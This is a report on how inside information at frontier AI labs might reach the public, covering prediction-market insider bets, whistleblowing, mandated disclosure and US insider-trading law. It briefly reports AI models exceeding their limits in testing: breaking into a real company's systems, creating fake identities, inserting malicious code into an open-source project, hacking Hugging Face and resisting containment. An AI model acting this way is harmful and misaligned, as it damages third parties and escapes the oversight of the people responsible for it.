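# Inside information at frontier AI labs: markets, whistleblowing or mandated disclosure

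## What people inside AI labs know, and three ways it can reach the public

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Their employees learn before outsiders, sometimes by months, what a new model can do, when it will go on sale and what went wrong in testing. Some of this information never becomes public. Competitors and investors have always wanted it. Governments now want it too, and so do companies whose computers a model might break into during testing, as happened more than once in 2026.

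People disagree about how inside information at AI labs should reach the public. Some would let employees bet on what they know, so that market prices reveal it. Others would rather protect employees who report a danger, and perhaps pay them, or legally require companies to publish what they know.

Inside information, in this debate, means facts not yet public that a person holds through a job or another relationship of trust, and that would move a price if they came out. How the person learned the facts matters as much as whether they are secret. An engineer who saw a launch date on a lab's internal calendar has inside information, but an analyst who correctly guessed the date from the lab's job advertisements does not. NC State's *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*, a university explainer, gives the older example of investors who gain a legitimate advantage by using satellite images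 of parking lots to predict big retailers' sales.

### Launches, capabilities and incidents

Launch information concerns what a company will release and when. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical abilities in cyberattack. On 1 September the company announced that it would soon release Astra broadly after all, but would at first limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) discusses this step alongside the company's plans to sell shares to the public. Some OpenAI staff must have known the schedule before each announcement, while everyone else was guessing. Launch information soon becomes public, because anyone can check whether and when a model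 was released.

Information about what a model can do may have no such day. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using a model called "Model 2", which it had no plans to release, for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks that a model carries out by itself over many steps). According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one between two of its earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos. Anthropic also told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never means to release. Outsiders cannot buy access to Model 2 and test it, so they have to rely on what Anthropic chose to disclose.

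Incident information concerns what has gone wrong, which even insiders may not know. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the chronology. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what its models did in such tests, and on 30 July it reported three break-ins. That search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling material for an outside evaluator. They found the January case, and Anthropic published it on 9 September. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. For about seven months, Anthropic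 had evidence of the break-in in its files, but apparently nobody knew about it. A scheme for rewarding or protecting employees who speak could have revealed it sooner only by giving someone a reason to look.

Other incidents are safeguard failures that involve no dramatic event. Anthropic runs automated filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Those filters were off for 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites a document the company published in August. People outside the company would have seen no sign of this failure.

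Sometimes, though, an outsider such as a government tester or a victim has the evidence and can make it public without any lab employee taking a risk. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own cyber testing, including attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists these alongside an attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

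### How far apart inside and outside are

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gives the broadest account of the gap. The Axios report, published on 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources. According to them, both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and have found these difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe that the companies can release the models safely. Some think researchers will solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only.

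The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't tell how many of them ran the tests themselves and how many only heard about them. The claim that the labs hold stronger models than they sell is easy to believe, because results from those models are already public. Mills points to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood for more than 150 years, which an Anthropic mathematician produced with an unreleased version of Claude. The claim that the strongest models resist control is harder to accept. Unreleased models also carried out the Hugging Face attack, which gives this claim some public support, but the rest of the evidence is the sources' word. The companies did not dismiss the worry. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

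A narrower comparison is possible at Anthropic, because METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, read both the public and private versions of the company's *Risk Report* (2026). The report assesses whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe, and the company published it in August with some passages removed. It covers how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, since a lab whose models help to build their successors may leave outsiders less time to react. Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures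 that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

The public wording contained nothing false, but it could have led a reader to think that a doubling was some distance off, when by the company's own numbers it was within rounding error. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic on the larger question, that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

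METR then made its own estimate from evidence Anthropic supplied between August and the end of October: benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal metrics from training and conversations with researchers. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though Brinsa notes that a rate of 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. That range is wide, and readers cannot see most of the evidence behind it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the ground that the details could speed up other AI developers.

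That reason deserves some weight. If faster AI development is itself a danger, publishing instructions for it is unlikely to make anyone safer, and any method of getting information out of a lab will face the same problem. Still, readers must take METR's judgment largely on trust.

The terms of access also matter, because when a company can block publication, the public sees only the reviews it allows. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic cut nothing from that review, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

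### How a price can carry a secret

The proposal to let insiders bet relies on prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. Kalshi and Polymarket are two of the largest. The usual contract, called an event contract, pays $1 if a stated event happens by a stated date and nothing otherwise. Until then, it trades between $0 and $1.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a lab releases a certain model by 31 December, and it trades at $0.10. A buyer with $1,000 gets 10,000 contracts, which pay $10,000 if the model comes out in time and nothing if it doesn't. At that price, a buyer breaks even on average when the release has a 10% chance, so people often read the price as a probability. This reading is rough. NC State cautions that prices also reflect how easily traders can buy and sell, how they feel about risk, and frictions in trading.

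An employee who has seen the release plan and puts the chance of release at 95% would expect each contract to pay $0.95 on average. Contracts cost only $0.10 at first, so the employee has reason to buy. Buying uses up the cheapest offers and raises the price, and the employee has reason to continue until the price nears $0.95 or the money runs out. An outsider who sees the price climb from $0.10 to $0.60 can infer that somebody with money at stake thinks the release is likely, but not who that person is or why they think so.

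The employee's profit comes from the people who sold at $0.10 without knowing about the plan. Economists call this kind of loss adverse selection, and traders who expect it offer worse prices or stay away.

Employees can also profit from bad news. If the contract trades at $0.80 and an employee knows that the launch will be delayed, a bet against it costs about $0.20 and returns five times the stake. Confirming what the market already believes earns little, because a correct bet at $0.95 makes only five cents per contract. The reward therefore depends on how wrong the public is, not on how important the matter is. A surprising launch date could earn an insider more than a grave incident that most traders already suspected.

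All of this assumes that somebody can eventually tell whether the event happened. The venue decides this under the contract's written rules, and its decision is called the resolution. Resolution is usually easy for a launch, but it may never happen for a model that stays inside the company or a break-in that nobody has found.

### Who speaks, who gets paid, who can check

In this report, tradable disclosure means letting insiders profit from trading on what they know, so that the price movement informs the public. Each employee decides alone whether to trade and doesn't have to put anything into words. The traders on the losing side pay for the insider's profit. The risk of losing money is a real safeguard against idle rumor, but outsiders see only a price and cannot readily tell an insider from a lucky guesser. After the United States and Israel began strikes on Iran in 2026, one Polymarket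 account made roughly $553,000 on the removal of Iran's supreme leader. NC State stresses that a profitable, well-timed bet does not by itself establish that the trader had improper information. Labs do not welcome the practice (OpenAI has dismissed an employee over such bets), and trading on an employer's secrets can break the law.

In a protected disclosure, an employee reports wrongdoing or danger, and the law forbids the employer from retaliating. One person again decides whether to act, but that person has to state a claim to a regulator or some other recipient, and can hand over documents. A recipient with legal powers can then demand more information. Most people who report get no money, though some schemes pay a reward. The public may hear nothing until an investigation ends.

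Employees also speak up without any such arrangement. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Unlike a price movement, a warning like that has a named person's reputation behind it. The researcher gave up a job, and readers could weigh the argument without having any internal records to examine.

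Mandated disclosure takes the choice away from the employee. Lawmakers decide in advance which facts a company must report or publish, and the company's managers write the report. Nobody earns money by disclosing; the company bears the expense and may be fined if it stays silent. Checking the report is the weak point, because the company that writes it also has the most to hide. An inspector or outside evaluator can help, but METR's experience suggests that their usefulness depends heavily on what they are allowed to see and disclose. A duty to report also covers only what the company has found, so it would not have covered the January break-in until August unless the law had also required the company to search its logs.

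A government could combine these routes, for example by requiring labs to file reports and protecting employees who say a report is false. The sharper disagreement is over whether someone who learns something important inside an AI lab should be able to profit by betting on it, if the bet is also how everyone else finds out. A market might reveal facts that employees would otherwise keep to themselves, and do so faster than any regulator. It might also reward gossip about launch dates without revealing the dangerous secrets, and give the people closest to a model a reason to leak information, cause delays or let something go wrong.

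## Documented bets by employees of AI companies

At least one AI lab has fired an employee for using its confidential information to place bets, and US prosecutors have charged a Google engineer with making about $1.2 million that way. Accounts whose owners have not been publicly identified have also placed many well-timed bets.

### The dismissal at OpenAI

Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee, after an investigation, for insider trading on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes much of the article. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, had told staff earlier in the year that the employee "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)." Wired called the firing the first confirmed case of a large technology company dismissing someone over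 such trades.

OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders don't know how much money was at stake, whether the bets won, or whether they concerned a product launch or something more serious. The finding also comes from the employer, not a court. Still, OpenAI had little to gain by inventing an embarrassing leak, so this is good evidence that at least one person at a frontier lab bet using inside information.

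### Suspicious accounts around OpenAI's launches

Polymarket records its trades on a public ledger, the Polygon blockchain. Anyone can see what each account (or "wallet") bought and when, but not who owns it. Unusual Whales, a financial data platform, searched these records and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, according to results Wired published alongside the news of the dismissal. The criteria for flagging them included account age, trading history and investment size. The bets concerned the release dates of products such as GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser, and whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive.

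In the 40 hours before the browser launch in October 2025, 13 wallets with no trading history appeared on Polymarket and together bet $309,486 on the right outcome, or about $23,800 each. "The tell is the clustering," Matt Saincome, the chief executive of Unusual Whales, told Wired. It would be odd for 13 unconnected newcomers to choose the same question for their first bet and each stake that much on it.

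They may not have been 13 people, however, because anyone can open several wallets. A single employee could have made all these bets, or a confident outsider could have made them to split up a large position. For the same reason, there may be fewer than 60 leakers behind the 60 flagged wallets.

Some flagged traders may also be copying others. *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (Allyn, 2026) describes how users of the chat service Discord look for large, unusual trades and urge each other to copy them. ACDC's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* reports similar copying in contracts on military events. A search for clusters may therefore flag both an insider who bets early and the strangers who copy the bet.

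Even a fairly accurate filter can flag mostly innocent people when insiders are rare. Suppose 1,000 new accounts bet on AI launches and ten belong to insiders. A filter that catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990 will flag about 28 accounts, about 20 of them innocent. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real ones because nobody has a list of confirmed insiders to test the filter against.

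People also tend to examine winning bets after the event. Judging how unusual the 13 browser wallets were would require knowing how many new wallets bet similar sums on launch dates that turned out to be wrong.

The bet on Altman shows how an ordinary trader could look like an insider. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never bet again. The trader might have been a board member's friend, but the press was already reporting talks about Altman's return, so it might also have been someone who had read the news.

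The evidence doesn't fully support Saincome's claim to Wired that the data "tells me this is happening all over the place." It better supports Saincome's comment on the browser bets, that so many new wallets raise "a real question about whether the secret is getting out."

### GPT-5.2 and Gemini

Journalists have found similar patterns around other model releases. In December 2025, The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* described a handful of accounts that had bet in the previous week on OpenAI releasing a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000.

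The Deep View's *Prediction markets* doubted that the four accounts belonged to insiders, asking why anyone with a job at one of the world's most valuable companies would risk it for a few thousand dollars. The accounts made about $3,250 each on average, which is little compared with a salary at a lab. But the dismissal at OpenAI suggests that people do take such risks, although nobody outside the company knows how much that employee stood to win. The owner of a suspicious account also might not work at the lab. A contractor, a business partner testing the model early or an employee's roommate might know the date and have much less to lose.

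ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, raised suspicions about three accounts that bet on when Google would release a version of its Gemini model. One trader, with no other trading history, put $17,810 on "No" for a release by 15 December and "Yes" for a release by 31 December, a combination that pays in full only if the model comes out in the second half of the month. Another account held more than $50,000 in the same market, though its previous five trades had averaged less than $50. The third had made only one earlier trade, a successful bet on another Gemini release that earned nearly $10,000.

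A sudden jump in bet size from $50 to $50,000 suggests unusual confidence, and betting on a narrow window of dates suggests a specific reason for it, but neither shows where the confidence came from. People who closely follow public clues, such as model names that appear early in software or a company's habit of releasing on certain weekdays, can also become very sure of a launch date.

### The Google engineer

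In the largest and best documented case, an employee of an AI company allegedly bet on inside information about search trends, not AI. Each December Google publishes "Year in Search", a list of the people and topics that trended most in its search engine that year. Polymarket began offering contracts on the 2025 list around October. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, a release by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, Google software engineer Michele Spagnuolo looked up the unpublished data and bet on it through an account called AlphaRaccoon. The prosecutors, who made the case public on 27 May 2026, allege that Spagnuolo risked $2,754,092 between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. These remain allegations, and Spagnuolo did not enter a plea at the first court appearance, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in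 $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026).

According to the criminal complaint, as reported in *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case* (Edelstein, 2026), Spagnuolo opened the data on 15 October in an internal tool with a banner marked "Google Confidential", and AlphaRaccoon placed its first Year in Search bets the next day. About three quarters of the money went on three bets against people coming first: $937,688 against the celebrity Bianca Censori, $613,587 against Pope Leo XIV and $509,149 against Donald Trump.

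That approach makes sense for someone who knows the winner. Only one person can finish first, so "No" pays out on everyone else, and it is most profitable on the favorites, where it is cheapest. The approach also lets a trader spread a large sum over several contracts instead of pushing up the price of one.

The complaint also describes a switch between bets that would be hard to explain by luck. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that Spagnuolo allegedly began by betting that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would finish first. On 27 November, according to the complaint, Spagnuolo checked the data again and saw that the singer d4vd had overtaken Lamar. AlphaRaccoon then bet on d4vd, whom other traders gave almost no chance.

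Outsiders spotted the account months before prosecutors said anything publicly. Discord users were recommending AlphaRaccoon's bets to each other before Google published the list. "AlphaRaccoon has alpha," one wrote, traders' slang for an informational edge. On 4 December Google accidentally put the results online five or six hours early, then took them down. Haeju Jeong, a trader and blockchain engineer, checked the account's bets against them, found that 22 of 23 were right and called the owner a Google insider. Gizmodo reported at the time that the evidence was circumstantial and that nothing firmly tied the account to Google.

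The score of 22 out of 23 is slightly inflated because the bets were not independent: a lucky guess at the winner would also have won every bet against that person's rivals. But the account did well across several lists. The Defiant noted that the account had also correctly bet that Charlie Kirk would be the most searched death of the year and that Sydney Sweeney, who had led for most of November, would not be the most searched actor. This record is much stronger evidence of inside knowledge than a single correct bet on a launch date, and prosecutors later alleged that the owner was a Google employee. Online sleuths can therefore be right about a trader with a long run of improbable wins, but this case is much weaker evidence that they are right about accounts that won once.

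Google put Spagnuolo on leave and said it was working with law enforcement. A spokesperson told Allyn that Spagnuolo had "accessed our marketing material using a tool available to all employees", but that betting on such information was "a serious breach of our policies." If every employee could open the tool, a very large number of people could have placed the same bets. A lab can try to prevent such bets by restricting who sees a launch date or a test result, but fewer employees can then notice when something is wrong.

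AlphaRaccoon also made over $150,000 in November 2025 by picking the exact day Google launched Gemini 3.0, Gizmodo reported. If prosecutors are right about who ran the account, a Google employee placed that bet. That would not prove the employee had seen the launch plan, and the allegations Sidley summarizes concern only Year in Search. Gizmodo added that the odds on the Gemini bet were much less lopsided than those on some of the search bets, so an informed guess is more plausible.

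### Launch dates, and almost nothing about danger

Sorted by the kind of information involved, the cases look like this.

| Bet | Information | Money | Evidence of inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed OpenAI employee | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI's own investigation |
| Google's Year in Search | Search rankings | About $1.2 million profit | Allegations in criminal and civil complaints |
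| Gemini 3.0, by AlphaRaccoon | Launch | Over $150,000 profit | Suspicion |
| OpenAI's browser | Launch | $309,486 staked | Suspicion |
| GPT-5.2 | Launch | Over $13,000 profit | Suspicion |
| Another Gemini version | Launch | Over $67,000 staked by two accounts | Suspicion |
| Altman's return | Company leadership | Over $16,000 profit | Suspicion |

None of these bets is known to have concerned a dangerous capability or a safety incident. The only significant uncertainty is about the dismissed OpenAI employee, who could have bet on any contract offered by Polymarket or a similar site.

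Traders can, to a limited extent, bet on what models are able to do. One Polymarket contract, whose terms Struct reproduces, paid out only if Google met three conditions by 31 January 2026. A Google model had to lead Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers, and Gemini 3 had to score at least 40% on both Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. A Google researcher who had seen unpublished test scores would have had an obvious advantage. The contract attracted 536 traders and $177,000 in volume, but nobody appears to have publicly alleged insider trading on it. The public also could not learn much about whether a model is dangerous from a high score on a mathematics test.

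A bet on a launch date might reveal a danger indirectly. When OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because of its possible hacking abilities, an employee who knew of the problem could have bet on a delay. But a chip shortage or a change in marketing plans would have lowered the price of a bet on an on-time release in the same way.

The lack of documented bets on safety secrets is weak evidence about whether employees would make them if they could. Unusual Whales could flag bets only where a contract existed, and most of the contracts in its analysis were on product release dates. Employees may have had no convenient way to bet on a failed safety test. They may also have thought it wrong to profit from one, or feared that the company would quickly identify them because so few people knew of the failure.

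### What staff may bet on

Few companies had explicit rules on prediction markets in early 2026. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) found only a handful with such rules among the more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and other businesses that Semafor contacted in the weeks after the OpenAI dismissal. OpenAI, one of the exceptions, had recently updated its policy to state clearly that employees may not use confidential information to bet on sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, and then fired the employee who did so. Google declined to comment to Semafor, but its statement in May made clear that it considers such bets a breach of existing policy. Anthropic's rules have drawn much less public attention.

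OpenAI bans employees from using confidential information for personal gain, a spokesperson told Wired. That wording seems to allow an employee to bet on an OpenAI launch using only public information. Other companies go further. The hard-drive maker Seagate bars "speculative activities where Seagate is the subject", according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to forbid all bets on outcomes tied to the employer and to have people in sensitive jobs disclose their prediction-market accounts. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reported that Apple set out restrictions for both employees and contractors in November 2026.

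Seagate's broader ban is easier to enforce than OpenAI's rule because Seagate only has to show that an employee placed a bet. OpenAI also has to work out what the employee knew at the time, and an employee who sits near a product team can always say that the date was a guess. But the broader ban also stops employees from betting when they have a well-founded opinion and no secret information, which matters to anyone who hopes that prices will reflect the views of people who understand the technology.

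The betting sites have tightened their rules too. Polymarket now forbids trades by people who might hold confidential information about a contract or could influence its outcome, according to *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). Kalshi also bans insider trading, and in February 2026 it barred two users, including a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast. In June, Sidley noted that a leading platform would require some users to verify their employer before trading in markets at higher risk of insider trading.

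All these rules depend on someone connecting an account to a person. In the Google case, Edelstein writes, the connection came from about $150,000 that moved in November 2025 from a wallet linked to AlphaRaccoon, through a currency-swapping service, to an account that Spagnuolo had opened with an Italian identity card. Spagnuolo's professional profile describes expertise in this kind of tracing, including the creation of an early tool for analyzing Bitcoin transactions.

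## What the law forbids, and what remains unsettled

US law does not ban trading on secret information as such. Prosecutors usually have to show fraud, meaning that the trader deceived someone to whom they owed a duty of trust. An engineer who bets on an unannounced model release knows more than the person on the other side of the bet, but that alone is not a crime.

### Whom an insider deceives

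The older theory of insider trading, called the classical theory, covers people who trade their own company's shares. Executives and employees owe a duty to shareholders, so an executive who buys a shareholder's stock while hiding good news cheats someone they are supposed to serve. The insider must either disclose the news or not trade.

This theory does not cover traders who owe no duty to a company's shareholders. Vincent Chiarella worked for a printing firm that handled takeover documents, worked out which companies the buyers were targeting and bought shares in them. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because he owed no duty to the shareholders of those companies.

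The Court closed much of the gap in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner at a law firm whose client was planning a bid for the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. O'Hagan owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders either, but the Court held that he defrauded his firm and its client by secretly trading on information that belonged to them. Lawyers call this misappropriation, which means secretly trading on information entrusted by an employer or other source, in breach of a duty to that source.

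Most bets by lab employees on prediction markets fit only the misappropriation theory. The person who sells a contract to an engineer is usually not a shareholder of the lab, and the engineer owes that person no special duty. The law treats the lab as the victim, even though the other bettors lose the money.

The lab's consent therefore matters too. The Court accepted in *O'Hagan* that someone who tells the source of the information about the plan to trade does not deceive it, and so does not commit this kind of fraud, though the trade may breach other duties. A lab could remove the basis for most misappropriation cases by openly allowing its staff to bet on launch dates. Supporters of tradable disclosure might need a willing employer more than a new law. But a lab seems very unlikely to agree to bets on its own safety failures, and the betting sites' rules would still be an obstacle.

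### How the ban reaches event contracts

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates futures and similar contracts, adopted Rule 180.1 in 2011. The rule bans deception in connection with those contracts, and much of its wording comes from the main rule against fraud in share trading. JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* notes that Rule 180.1 does not expressly prohibit insider trading, because commodity markets have always relied on informed traders. A grain company that knows its own harvest has failed may trade wheat futures on that knowledge, because it has not taken anyone else's secret.

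A lab employee is in a different position because the secret belongs to the lab. To win a case under Rule 180.1, the government must show that the employee owed the lab a duty of confidence, knowingly used important nonpublic information in breach of it, and did so in trading a contract the CFTC has power over. Lawyers are mainly disputing the CFTC's power over these contracts.

The CFTC applied the rule to prediction markets in an advisory on 25 February 2026, which discussed two users whom Kalshi had just punished. According to the law firm Katten, one user could control the outcome of the event, and the other knew the outcome in advance. The second user, MrBeast's video editor, did not cooperate with Kalshi's investigation. According to JD Supra, the editor had to give up $5,397.58 in profits, pay a $15,000 penalty and stay off Kalshi for two years.

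Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* warns that employees who bet with confidential company information can violate a duty they already owe the company. In its advisory, the CFTC told traders how it reads the existing rule, but did not create that duty or any new offense. Courts can disagree with that reading.

### The soldier and the engineer

Prosecutors in Manhattan brought the first criminal case two months later, on 23 April. They accused Gannon Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces, of betting on a secret raid that Van Dyke had helped to plan. ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) reports that the indictment lists 13 trades between 27 December 2025 and 2 January 2026, costing about $33,934 and including bets that Nicolás Maduro would soon lose power in Venezuela. US forces captured Maduro on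 3 January, and the bets allegedly made Van Dyke about $409,881. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began on 7 December.

Three of the counts rely on the Commodity Exchange Act, the law that gives the CFTC its powers. A fourth alleges wire fraud, a scheme to obtain money or property by deception over electronic networks. According to Intelligize, the CFTC's parallel civil case is its first use of the "Eddie Murphy Rule", which bars government employees from trading futures, options or swaps on confidential government information. The rule is nicknamed after the film *Trading Places*, in which Murphy's character profits from a stolen crop report. It would presumably also apply to a federal employee who tested an AI model and then bet on the results.

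Van Dyke's lawyers called the charges novel. Prosecutors replied that he had promised to keep information confidential and then used it for profit. "That theory of criminality is not new," they said (ABC News, *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal*, 2026). *O'Hagan* supports the prosecutors' theory, though that case involved shares.

At trial, the defense is likely to rely partly on factual arguments. The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*, a Reuters story, quotes defense lawyer Mark Geragos as saying that "all of this information was out there." The lawyers may also argue that military policy on such bets was unclear. An AI lab employee could make the first argument if rumors of a release were already circulating. The second would be much harder to make at OpenAI, whose policy explicitly covers such bets.

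Michele Spagnuolo, the Google engineer accused of betting on Year in Search, is charged with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The CFTC has also sued to make Spagnuolo give up the profits, pay penalties and stop trading. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) calls this the first prediction-market insider trading case against an employee of a public company. The case matters more to the labs than Van Dyke's because the secret belonged to a business.

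Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court on 2 September to dismiss the charges. They argue that the bets were not swaps, that US law does not reach a Swiss resident trading on an offshore site, and that the search data had no commercial value to Google. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

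### Whether a bet is a swap

In ordinary finance, a swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, for example to protect one of them against a rise in interest rates. The Commodity Exchange Act defines the word much more broadly, to include a contract that pays out depending on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence." Almost any event has some economic consequence, so on a literal reading most event contracts are swaps.

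Van Dyke's lawyers want a narrower reading, in which a swap needs a direct connection to an economic outcome. "This is gambling, not hedging," defense lawyer Daniela Manzi told the court on 7 October. Judge Margaret Garnett asked Manzi to consider Venezuela's oil wealth, according to Fisher (2026) in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*. The CFTC makes the same point in its civil complaint, citing possible effects on crude oil prices. Tupikova (2026) reported in *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* that prosecutors called the contracts "inherently economic".

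Judge Garnett did not dismiss the case but left the swap question for the trial, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, so the government must still prove its theory. Van Dyke's lawyers have raised the same objection in the CFTC's civil case, which is before a different judge, Andrew Carter.

Most other rulings on the word "swap" come from disputes over sports betting. Kalshi and its competitors say that their contracts are swaps, which would leave regulation to the CFTC instead of state gambling authorities. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* reports that federal trial courts in Ohio and Michigan ruled against this view in March 2026. A judge in Tennessee had accepted it, according to SportsLine's *Federal judge rules that event contracts fit the definition of 'swaps'* (2026). Tupikova's *Novig Contracts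 Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules* (2026) reports that in November a judge in Manhattan, where prosecutors have brought both insider cases, ruled that sports contracts on a site called Novig are not swaps.

The appeals courts have split too. The Third Circuit sided with Kalshi against New Jersey earlier in 2026. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and Tennessee, later adopted a narrower test. By October, prosecutors were arguing that the Maduro contracts would meet even the narrower test. Jacobs argued in *A Swap By Any Other Name, Part II* (August 2026) that the Supreme Court needs to settle the matter.

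A ruling that a bet on a football game is not a swap would not settle whether a bet on an AI model is one. Sidley considers the government's argument weaker for the Year in Search bets than for the Maduro bets, because the search rankings mainly affect Google's own revenue. The release of a frontier model can affect the lab's customers, competitors and chip suppliers. A lab employee would therefore probably find it harder than Spagnuolo to persuade a judge that the bet was just gambling. A bet on which chatbot tops a popularity ranking is closer to the Google case.

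Winning the swap argument would not make insider betting legal. The wire fraud charge doesn't depend on whether the contract is a swap, and states could treat the contract as a wager under their gambling laws. But the federal government would lose its most convenient tool. Debevoise lawyers write in Law360's *How 'Swap' Fight Underpins Prediction Market Enforcement* that federal enforcement authority "hangs in the balance."

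### Bets placed from abroad

US courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the country unless Congress has said otherwise, which helps a Swiss resident like Spagnuolo. But Congress has extended the Commodity Exchange Act's swap provisions to foreign activity with a direct and significant connection to US commerce.

Spagnuolo allegedly took information from a US employer, which the government can cite as a link to the United States. But Debevoise notes that the criminal complaint contains few facts connecting his conduct to the country, and reads the case as a sign that prosecutors take a very broad view of their authority. Lawyers at Akin, in Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, expect the case to help clarify how far the law extends abroad.

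The answer matters to the labs because many of their researchers work outside the United States. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London. If Spagnuolo wins on this point, a researcher there might face dismissal and liability under British law, but not prosecution in Manhattan.

Even within the country, the place of trial can affect which arguments are open to the defense, because federal appeals courts read the fraud laws differently. Van Dyke's lawyers argued on 1 December that New York was the wrong place for the trial, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026).

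### Whether a safety failure is property

When prosecutors charge an insider with wire fraud, they usually argue that the confidential information itself was the property taken. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), in which a *Wall Street Journal* reporter leaked the contents and timing of upcoming columns to people who traded on them. The Court reasoned that the columns were the newspaper's stock in trade and that it had the right to decide when to publish them.

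*United States v. Chastain* (2025) limited when misusing confidential business information counts as wire fraud. Nathaniel Chastain, who worked at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, bought items shortly before the company featured them on its homepage, then sold them at a profit. A jury convicted him of wire fraud. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, threw out the conviction because the trial judge had not properly explained to the jury when confidential business information counts as property. According to Sidley's summary, the information must have independent economic value to the business, much like a trade secret, and taking it must cause commercial harm. OpenSea's choice of featured items was not central to its business model.

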